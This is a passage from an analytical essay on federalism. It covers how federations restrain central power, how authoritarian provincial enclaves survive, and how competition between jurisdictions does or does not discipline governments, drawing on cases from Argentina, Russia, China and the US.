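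The punishments were usually milder than secession. When John Adams's administration jailed opposition newspaper editors, the backlash helped Thomas Jefferson's party win the election of 1800 and hold power for the next twenty years. Voters had roughly agreed on the limits of government power, and politicians learned that they would lose office if they exceeded them.

In 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. De Figueiredo and Weingast read this doctrine, called nullification, as an attempt to let states leave the union one law at a time, with almost no penalty. If every state had done the same, the national government could not have enforced anything. President Andrew Jackson defeated nullification but gave Southern politicians most of what they wanted, through a new consensus that the national government should stay out of most economic matters, which also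 kept it away from slavery. Enslaved people had no say in this bargain. It was self-enforcing for the politicians who made it, and it lasted about a generation because Jackson's Democrats kept winning elections with it.

States can sometimes coordinate against the center even when no constitutional line marks the limits of its power. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to take back the provinces' fiscal powers. The governor of Guangdong refused at a meeting of governors, and so many others agreed with him that Li gave up. De Figueiredo and Weingast count this as a success for the trigger, but the success lasted only until the center's 1994 tax reform.

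### Russia from Yeltsin to Putin

Russia in the 1990s had both of Riker's problems. It inherited a Soviet state in which regional governments had been agents of Moscow, and nothing reliably limited the new center's power. The center was also short of money. Many regions took power for themselves, and President Boris Yeltsin's government accepted most of these moves, short of outright independence.

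Yeltsin's government also bargained with the regions separately. Starting with Tatarstan in 1994, it signed individual treaties with more than forty regions, each with its own terms. De Figueiredo and Weingast, drawing on work by Steven Solnick, argue that this suited the center because it could outmatch any single region but perhaps not all of them together. The separate terms also meant that no two regions were defending quite the same limits on Moscow's power. De Figueiredo and Weingast give a similar explanation for the war in Chechnya, which had declared independence. If Moscow had let Chechnya go without a fight, every other region would have concluded that it could leave with little risk.

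De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, compared Russia to the United States under the Articles of Confederation. They saw a standoff in Russia in 1997 between the center and the regions, with neither side strong enough to win. They also warned that an overly strong center can take so much from its members that they no longer benefit from the union.

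By then President Vladimir Putin had ended the standoff. In 2000 he appointed seven envoys to supervise the regions and gained the power to dismiss governors who broke federal law. He also proposed a bill to remove the governors from the upper house of parliament, where they had been able to act together. They rejected it at first, then accepted a version that phased them out by January 2002. After terrorists seized a school in Beslan in 2004, he abolished the direct election of governors and began nominating them himself. Elections returned in 2012, but a candidate now needs signatures from local councillors, most of whom belong to the ruling party.

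The theory explains fairly well why the governors did not retaliate. They had no common line to defend, and rising oil prices gave Moscow more money to reward and punish them. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) lists three conditions under which regional governments are unlikely to resist: they depend on the center for money, the center has captured the courts, or it controls regional elections. Putin's Russia eventually met all three, and its regions then became what the article calls a "transmission belt" for central policy.

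The theory is less useful for prediction. A low chance of retaliation explains Putin's success, but the same divided regions had kept much of their power under Yeltsin. On its own, the model can fit either outcome, so predicting the change would have required estimating in 1999 how much Moscow stood to gain and how likely the governors were to act together.

### Bednar's imperfect safeguards

Bednar starts from the cost of retaliation. *The Safeguards of Federalism* (2008), a chapter of her book *The Robust Federation*, argues that governments rarely find it worthwhile to punish each other for small violations, and that threats between them can escalate quickly. A federation that relies only on retaliation will tolerate many minor abuses and occasionally come close to breaking apart. It needs milder penalties, and Bednar finds four sources of them:

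- Structural safeguards divide power within the national government or give the states a part in it, as in the German Bundesrat.
- Popular safeguards depend on voters, who can remove politicians who exceed their authority.
- Political safeguards come from parties that tie national and regional politicians together.
- Judicial safeguards depend on courts, which can rule against either level of government.

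No single safeguard protects against every threat. An upper chamber can slow an ambitious president but does little about a state that won't pay its share. Voters may punish the national government for overreaching, yet they have little reason to punish their own state for passing its costs on to its neighbors. A court depends on others to obey its rulings. According to de Figueiredo and Weingast, earlier work by Bednar and colleagues found that the US Supreme Court had policed the states better than it policed the national government. In *Coverage* (2008), Bednar argues that federations do best when one safeguard is strong where another is weak.

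Suppose, in the worked example, that courts and voters each react independently to half of all seizures, and that the center loses all its later rents if either reacts. At least one of them then reacts to 75% of seizures, which raises the largest prize the center will leave alone from 5.5 to 7.75. If a ruling party controls both the courts and the news voters see, courts and voters are likely to miss the same seizures, and the second safeguard adds almost nothing.

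More safeguards also mean more false alarms. In *Redundancy* (2008), Bednar describes each safeguard as observing a government's actions imperfectly and punishing once a threshold is reached. That threshold is often set for political or other reasons, so it may not be the right one for keeping a federation together. If two safeguards each independently punish an innocent government 10% of the time, at least one will do so 19% of the time. Members that are repeatedly punished without cause begin to find independence attractive.

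Bednar's popular safeguard resembles the shared line in the game, but she explains its origin differently. De Figueiredo and Weingast think people create it mainly when they design or renegotiate the constitution. Bednar (2007) argues in *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism* that it cannot exist at the founding. People watch courts and governments argue over their powers for years, and may gradually agree on what would be a major violation, even if they still disagree about minor ones. Russia's federation was less than ten years old when Putin began to dismantle it, which left little time for such agreement to form.

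Polarization can undo such an agreement. At a meeting of American state legislators in October 2025, covered in the Ford School's *Can federalism help overcome polarization?* (2026), Bednar said that ordinary people enforce the informal rules of democracy and must trust each other to do it. In her view, whether federalism calms national conflict depends on how far national politics has taken over local politics and whether people still have loyalties other than to a party.

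### The case for parties

Riker thought the parties mattered more than much of this machinery. If one party governs everywhere and its national leaders control it, they can decide what the states do, whatever the constitution provides. Notes on Riker's work at adambrown.info give the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, and Mexico under the long-ruling PRI as examples of federations whose formal division of power meant very little.

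Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004), in *Designing Federalism*, developed the more hopeful side of this idea. They regard constitutional clauses as "parchment barriers" unless politicians have personal reasons to respect them. They therefore divide federal design into three levels. The first and most familiar is the clauses about the states' powers, representation and right to secede. The second is the structure of the national government, including its executive and courts. The third, which they consider the most neglected, is the rules that shape parties and political careers, such as state and local election laws.

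They hope these rules will produce an integrated party, in which national and local politicians need one another to win. A president who strips the states of power then hurts the people who organize the president's campaign. A governor who sabotages the union damages the party label under which the governor may later run for president. Each side holds back to win the next election, so no state has to threaten retaliation. The United States has around half a million elected officials, most of them local, so its parties include many people with a stake in both levels. Ordeshook and Shvetsova had argued in *If Hamilton and Madison were merely lucky* (1995) that the American founders did not foresee how much parties would do to hold their federation together.

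Czechoslovakia shows what can happen without such parties. Filippov and colleagues note that its economic and ethnic conflicts were milder than in some federations that survived. But after communism, Czechs and Slovaks voted for largely separate sets of parties, so few politicians needed votes from both halves of the country. The winners of the 1992 election in each half negotiated the breakup within months.

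### Observations that could separate the accounts

Bednar includes parties among her safeguards, so the disagreement is about whether the other safeguards can work when the party system does not. The most useful cases are countries, such as Mexico, where the parties changed and the constitution stayed much the same. Mexico's states depended on the center for most of their money before and after the PRI lost the presidency in 2000, and the constitution's federal clauses changed little. Yet governors became far more powerful once the president no longer led their party. That favors Riker's account over one based on written limits or money.

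The evidence is more mixed for India's declining use of President's Rule, the suspension of state governments. The Supreme Court's 1994 ruling could explain the decline, but so could the lack of a majority party in parliament from 1989 to 2014. Party politics probably deserves most of the credit if the decline began in 1989, and the court does if it began only after 1994. The court also reversed two dismissals of state governments in 2016, when Narendra Modi's party held a majority, so it can sometimes restrain a dominant party.

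Putin took his first measures against Russia's governors in 2000, before his party, United Russia, existed. A centralized party therefore cannot have caused them, which counts against one simple version of the party theory. United Russia later helped make the measures permanent, and most governors had joined it by 2007. In 2000, most governors had weak party ties, which fits Filippov and colleagues' argument about missing integrated parties and the missing shared line equally well.

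Bednar's account is the hardest to test, because after any crisis one can usually find a safeguard that worked or several that failed. A fair test would specify in advance which safeguards a country has and which violations each should catch. If Bednar is right, a federation with several working safeguards should survive the loss of one, even its party system.

We could learn more from how politicians in the ruler's own party behave. If a shared line protects a federation, they should resist a flagrant violation even when it hurts their careers, whereas if parties protect it, they should resist mainly when the national leader can't end those careers. Brad Raffensperger's refusal to change Georgia's result in 2020 fits both accounts. Changing it would have been a flagrant violation, and Georgia's primary voters, not Donald Trump, controlled his renomination. In 2022 they chose him over a challenger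 Trump had endorsed. A better test would be a flagrant violation in a country where the ruler personally picks the party's candidates for governor.

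## Oppression inside the smaller unit

A governor strong enough to defy a president is also strong enough to mistreat the people of the state. Madison argued that small societies are unusually prone to tyranny two months before he praised the states as a defense against it.

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens who act together against the rights of others or the interests of the community. He reasoned that a small society has fewer parties and interests, so one of them is more often a majority. That majority also has fewer members, who live closer together and can more easily "concert and execute their plans of oppression". A mining company might employ most of the voters in one county and run its government, but in the whole country it would be one interest among hundreds. At the Constitutional Convention, Madison wanted to give Congress a veto over state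 laws, but the other delegates refused.

William Riker thought American federalism had given the states the tools to maintain slavery and then segregation. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H*, he ended his 1964 book by saying that anyone in the United States who disapproves of racism "should disapprove of federalism".

The American South also shows a gap in Madison's argument. He worried less about minority factions because he expected the majority to outvote them. But in 1890 most people in Mississippi and South Carolina were Black, and over the next few years a white minority took away nearly all of their votes.

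### How a provincial ruler keeps power

An authoritarian enclave is a province or state with an undemocratic government inside a country that is democratic at the national level. *Boundary Control* (Gibson 2005) explains how such enclaves survive, using the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that the stronger side in a conflict wants to keep it private while the weaker side wants to bring in outsiders. A provincial ruler therefore tries to keep conflicts local, while the opposition looks for help from national parties, officials and newspapers.

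One of Gibson's two cases is Santiago del Estero, a poor province in northern Argentina. Carlos Juárez first became its governor in 1949 and dominated its politics for half a century.

The ruler begins by taking control of local institutions. Juárez and his allies changed the provincial constitution in 1986 and 1997, which gave the governor more power over mayors and judges and skewed elections toward his Peronist party. In 2002 the party won 71% of legislative seats with 38% of the vote. When the province's largest newspaper reprinted national articles criticizing Juárez's wife, who was governor by then, the couple's supporters filed hundreds of lawsuits and local judges let them proceed. Facing ruin, the newspaper stopped reprinting such articles. The provincial intelligence service kept more than 40,000 secret files in a province of 800,000 people.

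Next, the ruler becomes the only link between the province and the capital. Nearly 90% of the provincial budget came from the national government, and Juárez decided who received the money, so even opposition mayors needed his goodwill. He chose his party's candidates for the national congress and won over the chief federal judge in the province. People with a complaint about Juárez had almost no way of reaching anyone who could act on it.

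The ruler then trades votes for non-interference. In December 1993 a financial crisis led to two days of riots, and President Carlos Menem used federal intervention, which allows Argentina's national government to take over a province. Menem restored order but left Juárez's network alone because it delivered votes. Juárez, then a senator, supported the constitutional change that let Menem run for a second term. In 1995 Juárez won back the governorship with 65% of the vote.

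Such trades are cheap in Argentina because small provinces have so much weight in the national legislature relative to their population. Every province has three senators, although the largest had 123 times as many people as the smallest in 2010, according to *Consecuencias políticas del federalismo fiscal argentino* (Gervasoni, 2013). A president can therefore win the support of a small province's governor and legislators with fairly little money.

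### Federal intervention as a remedy

Juárez fell when a local conflict became national. In February 2003 a woman collecting cattle bones found the bodies of two young women. The murders were soon linked to people close to Juárez. A human rights group organized silent marches. The Catholic bishop supported them and took the matter to the national justice minister, a devout Catholic with close ties to the church.

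President Néstor Kirchner had his own reasons to act, since Juárez had been slow to support him and had long been allied with his rivals. In April 2004 Kirchner removed the governor and had the couple arrested. His officials then ran the province's first clean election in generations, and his candidate lost to an opposition mayor, Gerardo Zamora.

This was an improvement, but it lasted less well than one might hope. Gibson notes that the winners had been dependents of the old machine. Zamora soon joined Kirchner's coalition. His wife succeeded him as governor in 2013, and he returned to the job in 2017.

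The power to intervene against local despots can easily serve a despot instead, so its effect also depends on the motives of whoever uses it. Menem had the same power as Kirchner and used it to protect an ally, and India's central government has often used President's Rule against its opponents. In the Mexican state of Oaxaca, Gibson's other case, Governor José Murat could remove local officials himself, and he used this power in 140 of the state's 570 municipalities in five years. Three opposition parties together controlled 71 municipalities after the 2001 elections and 47 by mid-2003.

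### Provinces that live on national money

The political scientist Carlos Gervasoni thinks Santiago del Estero's dependence on national money helps explain its politics. His clearest example, in *Hybrid Regimes within Democracies*, is Formosa, another poor northern province. Formosa raises 5% of what it spends and gets the rest from the national government. The provincial government employs 54% of formal workers there. The governor, Gildo Insfrán, won his first election in 1995 with 59% of the vote and the next five with at least 72%.

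Gervasoni compares such provinces to oil states. Rulers who don't need to tax people have less reason to please them, and can make workers, companies and newspapers depend on public money. They can withdraw advertising from a critical newspaper, or let public employees know that they may lose their jobs if they go to a protest. They seldom need violence, which would attract national attention.

To test this, Gervasoni (2011), in *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Democracy*, studied all 24 of Argentina's provinces, counting the city of Buenos Aires, from 1983 to 2007. He measured democracy with an index of objective signs, such as repeated reelection and lopsided majorities, for every governor's term, and with a survey of 155 experts on provincial politics that covered 2003 to 2007. Seven provinces, including Formosa and Santiago del Estero, were the least democratic on both measures, and all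 seven were among the biggest beneficiaries of national transfers. In *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (2010), the link between transfers and weaker democracy held after he controlled for economic development and tried several statistical methods.

Gervasoni also estimated how the vote for a province's governing party changes with transfers, other things being equal.

| National transfers as a share of the provincial economy | Typical districts | Predicted vote for the governing party |
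|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | City of Buenos Aires | 43.7% |
| 10% | Córdoba, Mendoza, Santa Fe | 45.7% |
| 25% | Misiones, Salta, Tucumán | 48.9% |
| 51% | Catamarca, Santiago del Estero | 54.4% |
| 63% | Formosa, La Rioja | 57.0% |

A difference of 13 points would decide most elections. But 24 provinces is a small sample, and a large vote can simply mean that a governor is popular. Causation may also run partly in the other direction, because governors who control many legislators can demand more money, as Juárez and other Peronist governors did in the 1980s.

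As Buehler pointed out in a review of Gervasoni's book, the theory doesn't explain why Tierra del Fuego has become more democratic even though it receives more money per person than almost any other province. *Fiscal Origins of Subnational Democracy* compares Tierra del Fuego with Santa Cruz and argues that the effect of this money depends on who controls it within the province. If the rules pass it on to municipalities, mayors have the money to challenge the governor.

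The word "authoritarian" may also be too strong for much of Argentina. *Measuring Variance in Subnational Regimes* (Gervasoni 2010) found no clear case of authoritarian rule in the survey. Traditional election fraud and physical repression were rare, though governors often had far more campaign money and media attention than their challengers and faced weak checks on their power.

### The Jim Crow South

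*Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), by the political scientist Robert Mickey, describes the Southern U.S. states from the 1890s to the early 1970s as authoritarian enclaves within a federal democracy. The Democratic Party ruled alone. It used poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries, backed by the threat of violence, to keep most Black people and many poor white people from voting.

Gibson later found the same methods of boundary control in the American South as in Argentina and Mexico. Southern Democrats supplied the national party with votes and used their seniority in Congress to protect the system at home. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt told Black leaders that he could not support a federal anti-lynching law because Southern committee chairmen would "block every bill I ask Congress to pass".

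Mickey's account of how these enclaves ended begins in 1944, when the Supreme Court struck down the whites-only primary. Court rulings against segregation followed, then the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and finally reforms that opened the national Democratic Party's conventions to more Black delegates. Mickey compares South Carolina, Georgia and Mississippi, whose leaders responded differently to the same pressure. South Carolina's leaders mostly gave way in an orderly manner, while Mississippi's fought, and in 1962 President John F. Kennedy had to send thousands of troops so that one Black student, James Meredith, could enroll at the state university.

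The federal government rarely sent troops, but its legal power was essential. The Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests and let federal examiners register voters. According to the US Commission on Civil Rights, the share of eligible Black Mississippians who were registered rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967. It is hard to imagine the state's own government achieving that increase even in thirty years.

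Congress acted only after years of protest by Black Southerners, including the marches in Selma, Alabama. Gibson argues that national intervention rarely works without organized local allies, and contrasts the 1960s with Reconstruction, the failed federal effort to protect Black rights after the Civil War. The contrast is imperfect because Black Southerners also voted and held office in large numbers during Reconstruction. The federal government stopped protecting them in the 1870s, so continued federal protection probably mattered at least as much as local organization.

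Riker softened his criticism of federalism after the civil rights reforms, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. That change seems right, because his objection applied most strongly to a federalism that left voting rights to the states.

### Measuring democracy in the American states

States still run elections and, in most cases, draw their own districts. In 2013 the Supreme Court disabled the part of the Voting Rights Act that required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grumbach 2022) presents the State Democracy Index, which tracks how states have used their authority over elections.

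Grumbach's index combines 51 indicators for each state from 2000 to 2018. They cover how fairly a state draws its districts, how easy it makes voting, how well it protects the integrity of elections, and results such as waiting times at the polls and whether policy follows public opinion. Grumbach then compared changes in states where Republicans took control with changes over the same years in states where they did not.

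Republican control lowered a state's democracy score by about half a standard deviation, a large effect. Much of the drop came from new district maps and voting rules after the party won state elections in 2010. Competition between the parties, polarized legislatures and changes in a state's racial makeup explained little. Grumbach concludes that national parties drive the changes, which weakens the hope that states will make independent decisions about democracy.

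The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *The Myth of Measuring Democracy*, an attack on an earlier version of the study, called such work partisanship dressed up as political science. The criticism has merit, because states score better if they allow same-day registration and let more people with felony convictions vote, and Democrats tend to favor both policies. The index therefore partly measures how much of one party's voting agenda a state has adopted. Grumbach replies that insisting on a definition of democracy that suits both parties would bias the research too.

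The criticism applies less to the measures of district maps, which can count against either party. Grumbach's *State Democracy Index 2.0* extends the data only to 2023, before Republicans in Texas and Democrats in California redrew their congressional districts for partisan gain in 2025. Grumbach acknowledges that the differences between states are now much smaller than they were under Jim Crow.

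### Unitary states and oppressive centers

Unitary states have local despots too. The Philippines is a unitary state, though it gives some regions limited autonomy. In 2009 the Ampatuan family, which ran the province of Maguindanao, had 58 people killed to stop a rival from registering as a candidate for governor. The family had delivered huge majorities to President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, much as Juárez had done for Menem.

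Still, Buehler argues that local leaders in unitary democracies usually have less control over spending, and that national transfers there tend to follow fixed formulas. Federalism probably makes an enclave easier to build, though it isn't necessary for one.

Oppressed people can sometimes leave, as about six million Black Southerners did between 1910 and 1970, but their leaving did not give the vote to those who stayed.

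A better reply to Riker is that the central government may be the oppressor. In 1850 Congress required Northern officials to help return people who had escaped slavery, and several Northern states passed laws to obstruct this. In Argentina, the experts Gervasoni surveyed rated the presidencies of Menem and Kirchner as less democratic than most provincial governments.

Before becoming presidents of Argentina, Carlos Menem and Néstor Kirchner governed La Rioja and Santa Cruz, two of the country's seven least democratic provinces. Gervasoni thinks they brought their habits to the presidency. La Rioja had hardly any independent judges, and as president Menem packed the Supreme Court. An undemocratic province can therefore produce the kind of national ruler whom strong provinces are supposed to restrain.

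### Powers that can resist and oppress

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak found that states need real control over courts, elections and police to restrain an aspiring autocrat. Juárez used his control over all three to stay in power. An American president cannot dismiss a governor, which protected Gavin Newsom of California from Donald Trump but also protected George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, from John F. Kennedy.

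Local tax revenue may be a partial exception to this trade-off. Gervasoni notes that the city of Buenos Aires paid for almost everything with its own taxes and was one of the few local governments that consistently opposed Kirchner and his wife, Cristina Fernández, who succeeded him as president. It also had the highest democracy rating in his expert survey. Many governors who depended on federal transfers, including some from an opposition party, supported the couple. Provinces that raise their own money thus seem both freer internally and better able to resist the central government. However, a province as poor as Formosa could not pay for its schools with its own taxes.

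In elections, a rule that keeps the federal government from interfering can also keep it from protecting voters. In 1965 federal examiners registered Black voters whom Southern officials had turned away. In 2026 the Justice Department sued states for their voter files, and the states' control of those files slowed the department down. A constitution that barred federal officials from state voter rolls entirely would have prevented both the registrations and the lawsuits.

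## Competition between jurisdictions and the right to leave

Economists have a theory about leaving that is more hopeful than the history of the Jim Crow South. It holds that a government that loses taxpayers when it treats them badly has a reason to treat them better, and that if the threat of their leaving works, hardly anyone needs to move.

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a place or organization, or moving one's money out of it, because of how it is run. Voice means trying to change it from within by voting, complaining or protesting. Hills notes in *Federalism and Public Choice* that writers on local government have relied on this contrast ever since.

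### Tiebout's towns

The theory originally addressed demand for public goods, not the abuse of power. In the 1950s, economists thought that no market could reveal how much people wanted public goods such as parks, because anyone asked to pay would understate their interest and hope to use the park at other people's expense. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live. Parents move to a town that spends heavily on schools, and golfers choose one with a municipal course.

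His model has seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what every town taxes and provides.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm the residents of another.
6. Each town has an ideal size, which depends on some fixed resource.
7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to shed them.

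Tiebout's example of a fixed resource is a beach. If 13,000 residents need 500 yards of it and the town has 600, the town cannot double its population. Anyone else who would like to live there has to accept the next best place.

Politicians hardly matter in the Tiebout model. Each town offers a fixed package of taxes and services, and the towns that attract enough people survive. Showing that exit restrains rulers also requires a theory of what rulers want. Even for its original purpose, the model has critics. Boadway and Tremblay (2010), in *Reassessment of the Tiebout Model*, call it "far from compelling" both as a description of federations and as a guide to designing them.

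### A government that wants as much revenue as possible

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modeled every government as a Leviathan that collects as much tax as it can and keeps whatever it does not have to spend on services. If moving costs nothing and all places are equally attractive, a local Leviathan that charges more than its services are worth loses all its residents, so it can keep nothing for itself.

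A less extreme example shows how the restraint works. Suppose a tax rate *t* leaves a share 1 − *kt* of the tax base in place, where *k* measures how readily people and money leave. Revenue is then *t*(1 − *kt*), which rises with the tax rate at first, peaks at *t* = 1/(2*k*), and then falls as more of the base leaves.

| Mobility (*k*) | Rate that raises the most revenue | Revenue as a share of the original base |
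|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |

Doubling mobility halves the tax rate that a greedy government will choose. It also halves the most revenue that any government can raise, including one that would spend it on hospitals.

Mobility depends partly on what neighboring provinces do. If all provinces raise taxes together, nobody gains by moving and *k* falls. Brennan and Buchanan expected governments to collude this way and ask the central government to enforce the agreement. It would collect a uniform tax, distribute the proceeds as grants and penalize any province that undercut the others. They therefore opposed revenue sharing. Carlos Gervasoni's finding that Argentina's least democratic provinces depended on national transfers is a second reason to be suspicious of revenue sharing.

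Brennan and Buchanan also saw that governments of attractive places can exploit their residents more. People will tolerate a lot to live near sunny beaches, and a company cannot move the oil under its wells. They therefore still wanted constitutional limits on taxes.

### Moving people, moving money and comparing neighbors

People often run together three mechanisms that protect different groups against different abuses.

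Moving to another town is slow and expensive. A family that leaves a badly run town usually has to sell a house whose price already reflects the bad government. The family takes the loss, and the town still has a house to tax. The economists Epple and Zelenitz argued in 1981 that such moves would not stop governments from overcharging, even in the long run. Drawing on a survey of more than 500 households, *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* argues more hopefully that even a small group of well-informed movers can push towns to improve services for everyone, much as careful shoppers keep prices down for other customers.

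Money moves between jurisdictions faster than people do, but investors and residents want different things from a government. An investor will avoid a province that seizes factories and may avoid one whose officials demand bribes, but has much less reason to leave one where the police beat protesters.

Voters can also compare their government with neighboring ones, without anyone having to move. Besley and Case (1992), in *Incumbent Behavior*, modeled this as "yardstick competition". In their model, some governors are honest and others pad the budget. Voters can see their taxes but not the true cost of services. If costs rise in several states at once, a governor who raises taxes much more than neighboring governors do is probably padding. Suppose half of all governors are honest and two states have identical costs. In the simplest version of the model, comparing the two states halves the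 chance that voters re-elect a dishonest governor, because that governor can pass off padding as high costs only if the other governor is dishonest too.

Besley and Case studied 266 American governors' elections from 1962 to 1989. Raising taxes made a governor more likely to lose, but less so when neighboring states raised theirs too. A one-dollar tax increase hurt a governor's chance of reelection about as much as a 25-cent fall in income per person.

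They also found that neighboring states tend to change taxes together. This is weaker evidence of yardstick competition, because neighbors share recessions and may copy one another's tax cuts to keep taxpayers. In their survey of the field, Agrawal, Hoyt and a colleague treat competition for taxpayers and yardstick competition as separate mechanisms. The election results support the yardstick explanation more directly, since fear of losing taxpayers would not explain why voters forgive a governor for raising taxes when neighboring states did the same.

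Comparing governments protects people who cannot afford to move, provided they have fair elections and news from elsewhere. Under Carlos Juárez, the province of Santiago del Estero had neither. Comparison also fails when neighbors share a fault. If one party chooses the governors of several adjoining states and all those states pad their budgets, each one looks normal. This is a correlated failure, in which a shared cause produces the same misconduct in several centers at once.

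### Market-preserving federalism

Barry Weingast turned these ideas into a theory of economic growth. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), he credited federalism with protecting markets in England and the United States, and more recently in China, and called the arrangement market-preserving federalism. In *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (2007), he illustrated its five conditions with countries that lacked some of them.

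| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each level of government has its own field of authority | There is no federalism to speak of |
| Lower governments have the main authority over the local economy | They cannot adapt policy to local needs, as in India before the mid-1990s |
| Goods, workers and money can cross internal borders | A province can shut out competitors and protect its own monopolies |
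| No government can count on a bailout | Provinces overspend, as in Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s |
| The center cannot change the division of powers alone | It can threaten defiant states, as in Mexico, where President Carlos Salinas removed over half the governors |

When all five conditions hold, a province that sells monopolies or seizes profits loses firms to its neighbors. Its officials then lose tax revenue, which the central government does not replace.

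How much the officials care depends on how much of the extra revenue they keep when the local economy grows. If 23 provinces put all their tax revenue into one pool and share it equally, each gets about four centavos of every additional peso it raises. According to Weingast, Chinese provinces kept 89% of additional revenue on average from 1981 to 1992. Mexican states kept about 23% in 1995, and Russian cities about 10%.

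The best evidence for the theory in *Federalism, Chinese Style* (Montinola, Qian and Weingast, 1996) is a comparison between firms owned by China's township and village governments and firms owned by the state. Township and village governments could not put up trade barriers and had almost no access to state bank loans. By 1993 their firms produced 30% of China's industrial output. About three million of these firms went bankrupt or changed owners in 1989, while the state bailed out almost all of its own loss-making companies that year.

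China's higher-level governments had more power to block competition and used it. In 1985 farmers in Jiangxi province were selling their pigs to richer provinces, so Jiangxi set up tax offices on its border, and pig production fell sharply. Almost every province had its own car factory. In 1992 China had more than 126 car factories, which made only about 10,000 cars each on average.

These contrasts make it plausible that competition disciplined the township firms, but they are weaker evidence for the theory as a whole. China's 1994 tax reform showed that the fifth condition had never really held, yet rapid growth continued. England had no federal constitution either, and Weingast counts it as federal only in practice. Since two of his three main successes were not legally federations, local control of the economy may matter more than federalism itself.

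It is also hard to say objectively whether a country meets the conditions. Weingast writes that India's states faced hard budget constraints, but later in the same work says India had long given larger transfers to states with larger deficits.

Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman objected in *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997) that the theory assumes too much about what politicians want. A governor may gain more from protecting a local company that funds the next campaign than from attracting new firms that might arrive in five years. Chinese county officials are another example, because they compete for promotion and can impress their superiors by collecting more tax. Lu and Landry found in *Show Me the Money* (2014) that stronger competition for promotion led to heavier taxation, up to a point.

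The theory also covers only some abuses. Montinola and colleagues state that market-preserving federalism does not require democracy or individual rights. It can give factory owners some protection from confiscation while leaving the government free to imprison dissidents.

### Regions that stop competing

Most models of competition for capital assume all regions start alike. Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, dropped that assumption and got nearly the opposite result for poor regions.

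In their model, output depends on a region's endowments (such as natural resources, location and an educated workforce), on private capital, and on infrastructure, which includes honest courts as well as roads. Governments choose how much of their budget to invest in infrastructure and consume the rest. When capital can move, every government has a new reason to invest, because better infrastructure attracts capital. But capital also leaves the poorly endowed regions, and infrastructure is worth less where there is little capital to use it. If the gap in endowments is large enough, the second effect outweighs the first, and governments in the poorly endowed regions invest less than they would if capital could not move.

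A numerical example using their formulas shows how large the gap has to be. Suppose half the regions are well endowed and half are poorly endowed, all start with the same amount of capital, and capital and infrastructure each have an exponent of 0.3 in the production function. The table shows how infrastructure investment changes when capital can move freely.

| Output of a well-endowed region from the same inputs | Investment in poorly endowed regions | Investment in well-endowed regions |
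|---|---|---|
| The same | +66% | +66% |
| 1.5 times as much | +27% | +96% |
| 2 times as much | −1% | +109% |
| 3 times as much | −33% | +118% |

Competition therefore disciplines similar regions well and very different ones badly. It also makes the initial inequality worse.

Cai and Treisman found a similar pattern among Russia's 89 regions in the 1990s. Regions with better endowments spent a larger share of their budgets on transport, communications and market institutions. The correlation was 0.48, or 0.27 without Moscow and St. Petersburg. Remote regions such as Tyva and Kalmykia let their infrastructure deteriorate and lost local savings to other places. Cai and Treisman rightly present this evidence as only suggestive, because poor regions might have invested just as little if capital had been unable to leave.

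### Races to the bottom and harm to outsiders

In a race to the bottom, governments cut taxes, welfare or regulation to attract business until all of them have cut more than their residents want. A state might be willing to pay for cleaner rivers if its neighbors did too, but keep its standards low for fear of losing a paper mill.

Competition could lower taxes by restraining greedy governments or by depriving good ones of revenue they needed, so falling taxes alone cannot show whether it helps or hurts. Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, distinguish the two effects using Swiss municipalities. In some, citizens vote directly on taxes, so tax policy probably reflects what they want, while in others elected officials have more freedom.

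Among Swiss municipalities where citizens decided directly, the smaller ones set higher taxes. This can happen because a municipality that drives away taxpayers also shrinks its canton's tax base, and a small municipality bears little of the canton's loss. The pattern disappeared where officials had more freedom. Brülhart and Jametti conclude that competition was holding down taxes that these officials would otherwise have set too high. Their conclusion assumes that direct democracy is a good measure of how far a government serves its citizens. The evidence also comes from a rich country where voters can challenge even the freer officials in a referendum. Brülhart and Jametti expect competition to do more good where officials have more freedom than in Switzerland, but the Swiss data cannot test that.

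Even tax breaks for individual companies are not always wasteful. *Race to the bottom?* presents a model in which competition between towns makes the tax breaks larger but may also send a firm to the town where it does the most good, because that town can afford to offer the most.

The case for competition is weakest when harm crosses borders, a possibility that Tiebout's fifth assumption rules out. Suppose a factory would bring a county $10 million in benefits, while its smoke would do $4 million of damage inside the county and $9 million outside. The county would gain $6 million by accepting the factory, but the overall result would be a $3 million loss. If the county charged the factory for all the damage, the factory would go to a neighbor that didn't. The people harmed outside the county can't punish it by leaving, because they don't live there.

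Like smoke, inflation can spread from one jurisdiction to others. In China, local governments pressed the local branches of state banks to lend, which increased the money supply and caused inflation throughout the country. According to Montinola and colleagues, each province blamed the others.

Governments can respond to harmful competition alone, by agreement, or through a higher authority (Agrawal and Poterba). A higher authority can set a minimum tax or pollution standard. Brennan and Buchanan's warning applies to minimum taxes, because one that ends a damaging race to cut taxes looks just like one that protects a cartel of greedy governments. Minimum pollution standards are easier to defend because they protect people outside a jurisdiction, to whom its government does not answer.

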